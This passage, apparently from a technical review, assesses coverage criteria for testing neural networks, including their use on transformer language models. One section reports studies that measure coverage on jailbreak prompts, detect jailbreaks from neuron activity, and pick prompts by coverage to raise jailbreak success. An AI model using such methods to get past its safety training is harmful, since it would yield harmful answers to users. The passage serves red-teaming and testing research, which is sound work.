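Wei Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems*, found that uncertainty scores identify misclassified inputs much better than coverage or surprise. Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization and Active Learning*, confirmed that DeepGini beats neuron coverage and surprise coverage, and found that simpler uncertainty scores do just as well as DeepGini. Their result is more convincing because they had previously worked on improving surprise.

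The 2024 study by Wang and others is more favourable to surprise, which did better than neuron outputs. But a criterion can do better than neuron outputs and still do worse than uncertainty, so this result alone is not a reason to prefer surprise to DeepGini.

Uncertainty has an advantage because an uncertain answer is evidence that the model may misclassify that particular input, whereas a gain in coverage only means that the input differs from those already chosen. Also, when neuron coverage uses a low threshold, a few images are enough to satisfy it, and it cannot rank the rest.

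Uncertainty has weaknesses too. It misses errors that the network makes confidently. In the small network, *y* is 3 for both (8, 5) and (3, 0), so no score based on the output can distinguish the wrong answer from the right one. It can also select near-duplicates. If the collection includes 50 almost identical smudged 4s, all of them may rank near the top, and labelling the other 49 after the first teaches the developers little. A criterion that rewards variety would give most of them no credit. Coverage may therefore be more useful for removing duplicates from a list ranked by uncertainty than for producing the list.

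### Coverage as evidence for a regulator

DO-178C sets out the code coverage aviation developers need, but guidance on neural networks is less specific. ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, a 2020 guide to testing AI-based systems, describes neuron coverage and several related criteria but, as a technical report, sets no requirements. Under the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance on machine learning, developers should show that their data are complete and representative of the conditions in which the system will operate. This is closer to an input-space criterion than to neuron coverage.

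A regulator requiring a certain level of neuron coverage would first have to specify the activation threshold and which parts of the network count as neurons, because both affect the score. Even then, developers could meet the target with poor tests. The digits that turned into 8s show how easily a generator can raise coverage without adding the kinds of input that matter.

High coverage doesn't rule out errors. Yan and colleagues report that adversarial examples are relatively easy to generate even after a test suite has reached full coverage. Full MC/DC doesn't prove that a program is correct, but it shows that tests have exercised every condition an engineer wrote, whereas full neuron coverage has no comparable meaning.

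Input-space criteria are more practical for regulators. A regulator can write a list of conditions, such as night, snow and heavy rain, before seeing any network, and apply the same list to every manufacturer. A developer can't make the list easier to cover by choosing a different activation function. The list can still miss conditions that nobody thought of.

### Using several criteria together

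If different criteria suit different purposes, testers could measure several at once. This helps only if the criteria provide different information. Yan and colleagues measured how closely the criteria agree, using Kendall's τ. For two criteria, τ also gives the share of pairs of suites that both criteria rank in the same order, assuming no ties:

share ranked in the same order = (1 + τ) ÷ 2

| Pair of criteria | τ | Pairs of suites ranked in the same order |
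|---|---|---|
| Boundary and strong activation | 0.94 | 97% |
| Section and boundary | 0.79 | 90% |
| Neuron (threshold 0.5) and section | 0.09 | 55% |
| Likelihood-based and distance-based surprise | −0.21 | 40% |

These percentages are rough. Yan and colleagues collected the scores while adding tests, and coverage can't fall as a suite grows, so the negative value presumably comes from combining results for different networks. Still, measuring strong activation in addition to boundary coverage clearly adds almost nothing. Neuron coverage and surprise are a more promising pair, because in the study of 800-input suites, neuron coverage followed the number of classes while surprise followed the share of errors.

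The drawback is that criteria which complement each other also disagree about which suite is better. Vekariya and colleagues' results for house numbers include an example:

| Suite | Neuron coverage | Distance-based surprise coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Original test images | 57.5% | 85.9% |
| Failures found with class dispersion | 81.1% | 60.9% |

Each suite scores higher on one criterion. One suite clearly beats another only if it scores at least as high on every criterion and higher on at least one. This gives a partial order, in which some pairs of suites have no winner. Clear winners become rarer with more criteria. If *k* criteria were unrelated, the probability that one of two suites scores higher on all of them would be 2 ÷ 2ᵏ, which is 50% for two criteria, 25% for three and under 2% for seven.

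A weighted average always produces a ranking, but the ranking can depend on the weights, and the data don't show which weights are right. With equal weights, the original house-number images score higher than the generated failures, 71.7 to 71.0. If neuron coverage counts for 55%, the generated failures score higher, 72.0 to 70.3.

Vekariya and colleagues suggest a faster alternative: guide the fuzzer with one fast criterion and let the others rise with it. This worked for neuron and section coverage. But on images of house numbers and traffic signs, the generated failures had lower likelihood-based and distance-based surprise coverage than the original test images, whichever criterion guided the fuzzer. This is possibly because many of the altered images exceeded the upper bound on surprise and no longer counted. Tracking neuron coverage as well would be slow, since fuzzing with it took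 almost nine times as long as with class dispersion.

Combining criteria works better when each serves a separate purpose. A tester can require a minimum score on each criterion, which avoids weights but means choosing several thresholds. The tester can also apply the criteria in sequence, as in the experiment on Java programs that selected tests by coverage until coverage was complete, and then by mutation. Harel-Canada and colleagues recommend searching for tests that do well on defects, naturalness and output balance together. Such a search keeps every suite that no other suite beats on all three, and a person who knows what the tests are for then chooses among them.

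## Coverage criteria on language models

Nearly all the experiments so far used networks that classify images or steer cars. The search terms for the survey by Guo and colleagues included deep reinforcement learning but not language models. Today's language models are transformers, and anyone who measures coverage on them has to decide again what counts as a neuron, an activation and an error.

### What changes in a transformer

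A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer and a feed-forward layer. In the attention layer, each token takes in information from other tokens. For example, in "the crew was not friendly", "friendly" might give "not" an attention weight of 0.6 and split the remaining 0.4 among the other tokens. The feed-forward layer has ordinary neurons, which process each token separately.

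Encoder-only models such as BERT process a whole text and usually classify it. Decoder-only models such as GPT-2 and Llama predict the next token, add it to the text and repeat. Encoder-decoder models such as T5 process one text and generate another, as in translation.

Each neuron therefore has one activation per token, and the tester has to combine them. Suppose a neuron outputs 0, 0, 1.6 and 0 on four tokens, and the threshold for neuron coverage is 0.5:

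| How the tester combines the tokens | Value | Neuron covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Highest output | 1.6 | Yes |
| Average output | 0.4 | No |
| Last token only | 0 | No |

Averaging also makes a neuron's brief reaction count for less in a longer text. If the text had eight tokens and the neuron still reacted to only one, the average would be 0.2.

Errors are also harder to define for language models, because an article can be summarised well in many ways, whereas a photograph of a cat has one correct label. Researchers who test text generation often measure how closely the output matches a reference text, which penalises good answers that are worded differently.

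### Mask neuron coverage

Sekhon, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *White-box Testing of NLP models with Mask Neuron Coverage*, adapted section coverage to transformers. They avoid combining tokens by giving every position in the text its own neurons. Word-level neurons are the numbers in a token's list, and attention-level neurons are the attention weights. For BERT, with texts of up to 128 tokens, the totals are:

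word-level neurons = 128 positions × 768 numbers × 13 layers ≈ 1.3 million

attention-level neurons = 128 × 128 pairs × 12 heads × 12 layers ≈ 2.4 million

Heads are attention calculations that run in parallel within one layer. The paper gives the first total as about 0.1 million, which looks like an arithmetic error. With ten sections per neuron, there are about 36 million obligations.

Many of these neurons have little to do with the model's task, so Sekhon and colleagues use two masks, one that selects important words and one that selects important pairs of words. To learn the masks, they insert an extra layer near the model's input and train it to ignore what it can while keeping the model's predictions the same. The model's own weights don't change. Coverage is then:

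(word sections reached + λ × attention sections reached) ÷ (all word sections + λ × all attention sections)

Here λ sets the weight given to attention, and only important words and word pairs count toward covering a section. The masks don't reduce the number of sections to cover. If "the" is unimportant, its activations in the second position don't cover any sections, but another text with an important word in that position can cover the same sections.

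The main experiment used the criterion to remove redundant tests. CheckList, a tool that generates test sentences from templates, supplied 23 kinds of tests, such as sentences with typos or changed names. The models had to judge whether a sentence was positive or negative. Sekhon and colleagues discarded the sentences that added too little coverage, about 63% on average. The table shows the change in the share of tests that failed, in percentage points.

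| Model | Masks | Best of ten thresholds | Average over the thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Yes | +13.8 | +1.6 |
| BERT | No | +13.5 | +1.1 |
| RoBERTa | Yes | +7.3 | −1.9 |
| RoBERTa | No | +6.7 | −1.1 |

Sekhon and colleagues emphasise the results for the best threshold, but a tester would not know that threshold in advance. On average, the remaining tests failed about as often as the original ones, as randomly selected tests would. The masks made little difference. If a suite loses 63% of its tests and the failure rate stays the same, it also loses about 63% of its failing tests. This loss is harmless only if the remaining tests expose the same faults as the removed ones.

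Sekhon and colleagues also used the criterion to choose extra training texts. On sentiment, accuracy was 90.41% with these texts and 90.45% with randomly chosen ones. On question matching, it was 91.03% with the chosen texts and 90.96% with random ones.

### Which criteria are affordable

Ren and colleagues worked out the memory and time that each criterion needs before deciding which to test:

| Criterion | Main cost | Tested |
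|---|---|---|
| Neuron | One yes-or-no record per neuron | Yes |
| Section, boundary, strong activation | Running training data to find each neuron's range | Yes |
| NeuraL Coverage (NLC) | One number for each pair of neurons in a layer | Yes |
| Causality-aware | The same for three chosen layers, plus a statistical test for each connection | Yes |
| Top-*k* | Sorting every layer's outputs for each input | No |
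| Sign-sign | Comparing every test with every other test | No |
| Combinations or paths of neurons | A number of obligations that grows exponentially | No |
| Importance-driven, neuron path | Relevance propagation | No |

A layer with 4,096 neurons has about 8.4 million pairs of neurons and 11.4 billion groups of three, so even small combinations soon become too many to cover.

Ren and colleagues mention six criteria in their abstract and seven in their introduction. They list seven in their results because they count NLC and its order-dependent version separately. Neuron and section coverage have three settings each and the other five criteria have one, for a total of eleven. Ren and colleagues report all eleven for BERT, T5 and Llama-2, giving 33 configurations.

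The study leaves out importance-driven coverage and neuron path coverage, which rely on relevance propagation, on the grounds that this technique is impractical for testing and works only on classifiers. It therefore provides no evidence about criteria built from explanations of a model's decisions.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, chose a different set of criteria, and only neuron coverage and NLC appear in both studies. They rejected section, boundary and strong-activation coverage because finding each neuron's range would mean running all the training data through the model again. They also rejected causality-aware coverage, which can take hundreds of times as long to compute as neuron coverage. They did test top-*k* coverage.

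Storing the models' internal states for 8,000 prompts took 5.2 terabytes, or about 650 megabytes per prompt. A tester who only wants neuron coverage can instead update one record per neuron and discard the states after each prompt.

### Errors compared with noise

Ren and colleagues tested whether coverage responds to errors or just to additional texts. They started with 5,000 correctly classified texts, spread evenly over the classes. They made a noisy copy of each text by changing characters or words without changing the model's answer, and an erroneous copy with an attack that did change the answer. Then they added either the noisy or the erroneous copies to the originals. They averaged each neuron's output over all the tokens in a text.

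The table shows the increase in coverage in percentage points, with noisy copies first and erroneous copies second.

| Criterion | Decoder-only | Encoder-only | Encoder-decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron (threshold 0.75) | 1.9 / 4.1 | 2.4 / 2.6 | 2.8 / 3.0 |
| 100-multisection | 3.8 / 4.2 | 2.8 / 2.9 | 4.2 / 4.4 |
| Strong activation | 21.8 / 22.6 | 19.4 / 20.1 | 20.6 / 20.9 |
| Causality-aware | 0.1 / 0.6 | 0.7 / 1.0 | 0.5 / 0.6 |

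Ren and colleagues conclude that errors add only 0.32% more coverage than noise, but they give 0.28% elsewhere in their results, and their figures for all 33 configurations average 0.23 percentage points. The discrepancy hardly matters, because noisy texts alone produced about 95% of the total increase in coverage. The difference between errors and noise was statistically significant in 16 of the 26 comparisons for which they report a test, so it is probably real, but too small to be much use for detecting errors.

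Neuron coverage on decoder-only models is an exception, since erroneous texts raised it about twice as much as noisy ones. This may be partly because an attack keeps altering a text until the model's answer changes, so the erroneous texts could be further from the originals than the noisy ones.

Strong-activation coverage rose most, possibly just because there were more texts. Suppose the testers find each neuron's maximum on *N* texts and then run *n* new texts of the same kind. Any text is equally likely to give the highest output, so the chance that a new text sets the record is:

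*n* ÷ (*n* + *N*)

Ren and colleagues mention using samples of 1,000 and 5,000 texts. If they found each neuron's maximum on 5,000 texts, another 5,000 ordinary texts should exceed it for 50% of neurons, and another 10,000 should do so for 67%. Measured coverage was 45% to 50% for the original texts and 62% to 70% after adding erroneous ones. These "corner cases" could therefore be mostly ordinary texts that happened to exceed the earlier maximums.

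### Variety and balance

Ren and colleagues then tested whether coverage reflects how varied a test suite is. They compared three suites: 5,000 different texts, 5,000 slightly altered copies of texts from a small sample, and a larger set of such copies. They expected the different texts to score highest and the smaller set of copies lowest. Kim and colleagues had disputed this kind of ranking for images.

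The class-balance experiment compared coverage on 2,500 texts from one class, 5,000 from the same class, and 5,000 split equally between two classes. Coverage was expected to rise in that order. The table shows how often each criterion gave the expected ranking.

| Criterion | Variety, classification | Variety, text generation | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 7 of 9 |
| Section | 8 of 9 | 6 of 6 | 9 of 9 |
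| Boundary | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Strong activation | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| NLC, both versions | 3 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 5 of 6 |
| Causality-aware | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| **Total** | **26 of 33** | **18 of 22** | **30 of 33** |

One of the 26 successes is doubtful because, for T5, the order-dependent version of NLC scored 0.479 on the different texts and 0.481 on the larger set of copies, when the different texts should have scored higher. Neuron coverage failed mainly at low thresholds, where BERT's coverage was already at or near 100% and had little or no room to rise.

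Part of the balance test is easy to pass, because a suite of 5,000 texts will usually have higher coverage than one of 2,500, whatever the texts contain. It is more informative to compare the two suites of 5,000, one drawn from a single class and the other from two. On Llama-2, doubling the number of texts from one class raised boundary coverage only from 31.3% to 32.7%, but the two-class suite reached 45.0%. With one apparent misprint corrected, the printed figures put the two-class suite ahead in 31 of 33 configurations.

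A criterion's ranking on images is a poor guide to its ranking on text. Boundary coverage was almost unrelated to the number of classes for image classifiers, but it passed every test of variety and balance for language models.

### Guiding the generation of texts

In their last experiment, Ren and colleagues used coverage to guide a fuzzer, which generated 10,000 new texts from 1,000 originals by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words.

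| What guided the fuzzer | Texts that changed the answer | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random changes) | 1,589 | Not reported |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 | 97 seconds |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 | 115 seconds |
| Strong-activation coverage | 1,801 | 157 seconds |
| All three | 2,045 | 265 seconds |

The combined criteria raised the success rate from 15.89% to 20.45%, matching the gain of 4.56 percentage points in the abstract. The introduction gives 3.35%, but no result matches that figure. Neuron coverage alone added 0.15 points, which could easily be chance.

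Any text that raises strong-activation coverage also raises boundary coverage, so adding strong activation to boundary coverage should not change which texts the fuzzer keeps. Ren and colleagues think the three criteria work well together because they capture different behaviour, but the benefit would have to come from combining neuron and boundary coverage.

The difference between the two fuzzers could also come from repeated changes, because the guided fuzzer keeps some altered texts and alters them again, while the random version appears to alter only the originals. A fairer control would keep the same number of altered texts, chosen at random, and give both versions the same running time. Equal time matters especially for text generation, where using all three criteria took more than two hours.

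### Coverage and jailbreak prompts

Jailbreak prompts are written to make a model give harmful answers it would normally refuse to give. Zhou and colleagues treat such answers as faults, so they don't need a single correct answer for each prompt. They measured coverage on four models with 125 million to 27 billion parameters, using the activations at the last token of each prompt.

They started with 1,500 ordinary prompts and added either 500 paraphrases of them or 500 jailbreak prompts. In their view, coverage under a good criterion should rise little for paraphrases and a lot for jailbreaks. The table gives the average relative change in coverage for attention layers.

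| Criterion | Paraphrases added | Jailbreaks added |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | +3.2% | +15.2% |
| Top-10 | +7.5% | +17.4% |
| Top-1 patterns | +33.0% | +33.0% |
| NLC | +2.8% | +44.0% |

The number of top-1 patterns rose by a third in both cases because nearly every prompt produced a new pattern, so it mostly reflected the number of prompts. The NLC figure is an average of results ranging from 5.1% on Llama-2 to 108.7% on the smallest model. Zhou and colleagues judge neuron and top-10 coverage relatively effective because their results were more consistent.

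The choice of layer can reverse the result. When Zhou and colleagues replaced 500 ordinary prompts with jailbreaks, without changing the size of the test suite, neuron coverage rose by 5.0% to 18.0% in the attention layers but changed by only −1.9% to +1.1% in the feed-forward layers. On the three larger models, jailbreaks and paraphrases also became harder to tell apart when the researchers read later tokens, which came from the model's answer.

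Coverage may rise on jailbreak prompts because they often have an unusual form. Zhou and colleagues point out that it also rose on two models without safety training. The study needed harmless prompts in an equally unusual form, like the noisy texts that Ren and colleagues used.

Zhou and colleagues also trained a classifier to recognise jailbreaks from the number of active neurons in each block, with an average accuracy of 93.6%. This could help monitor a model, but a detector for single prompts doesn't measure how complete a test suite is. In a small trial on one model, choosing prompts by coverage led to nearly three times as many successful jailbreaks by the last round as choosing them at random.

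### Criteria designed for language models

Wei and colleagues argue that most neurons in a language model have nothing to do with safety and only add noise to the score. Their criteria, called RACC, use a small set of harmful prompts to find a few directions in the model's activations. The score of a test prompt on one direction is:

score = direction · (activations of the prompt − average activations of the harmful set)

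For example, if the direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the difference from the average is (5, 0), the score is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 3. Three of the six criteria measure how well a test suite covers single directions, and the other three measure how well it covers combinations of directions.

Wei and colleagues required that coverage rise for effective jailbreaks, but not for harmless prompts or prompts that repeat the same idea. They report that RACC met these requirements better than neuron-level criteria on several models. But they built the criteria from harmful prompts, so it is not surprising that harmful prompts score well. It is harder to tell whether a high-scoring suite finds kinds of harm that the original set did not include.

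Li and colleagues measure coverage with the features of a sparse autoencoder. They prove that this gives exact feature coverage, while grouping texts by their raw activations only approximates it. The result is true by definition because the features they count are the autoencoder's own, so it doesn't show that those features match concepts the model uses.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers to detect concepts from a model's activations under difficult conditions, such as scarce data or wrong labels. Sparse autoencoder features sometimes did better than other methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a combination of those methods did not consistently improve results. Detecting concepts is a different task from measuring coverage, but these features may also add little to a coverage score.

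### How far the results apply to current models

The largest model Ren and colleagues tested has 7 billion parameters. They conclude that model size does not affect how well the criteria work, because the success rates for variety were similar on BERT, T5 and Llama-2 (8, 9 and 9 of 11 settings). Three models are too few to establish this, especially since they also differ in architecture. Zhou and colleagues tested a larger model, with 27 billion parameters, but used mostly different criteria.

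Text length may matter more than model size. Ren and colleagues cut most texts off at 128 tokens and the longest kind at 256, while people now give language models whole reports. If a neuron outputs 1.6 on one token of a 10,000-token text and 0 on the rest, its average output is 0.00016, which is below every threshold in the study. If the highest output were used instead, a few long documents might cover nearly all the neurons, because each neuron would have so many chances to activate.

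A further obstacle is that outside testers of a closed model usually see only prompts and answers, while its developers can also measure its activations. Outside testers can still use criteria based on inputs and outputs, such as requiring at least one test for each topic, language and type of request on a list.

*Prompt Coverage Adequacy* proposes checking a program's tests against the requirements in the prompt used to generate it, on the grounds that a small change to a prompt can greatly change the resulting program. The method was not designed to test the language model itself, but testers could apply the same idea to a chatbot by listing its written rules and writing at least one test for each.

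Outside testers could also run their prompts through an open model and measure coverage there. Like input distribution coverage, this method would rely on a separate network. It could show that 1,000 prompts are mostly paraphrases of each other, but not which parts of the closed model they exercise.
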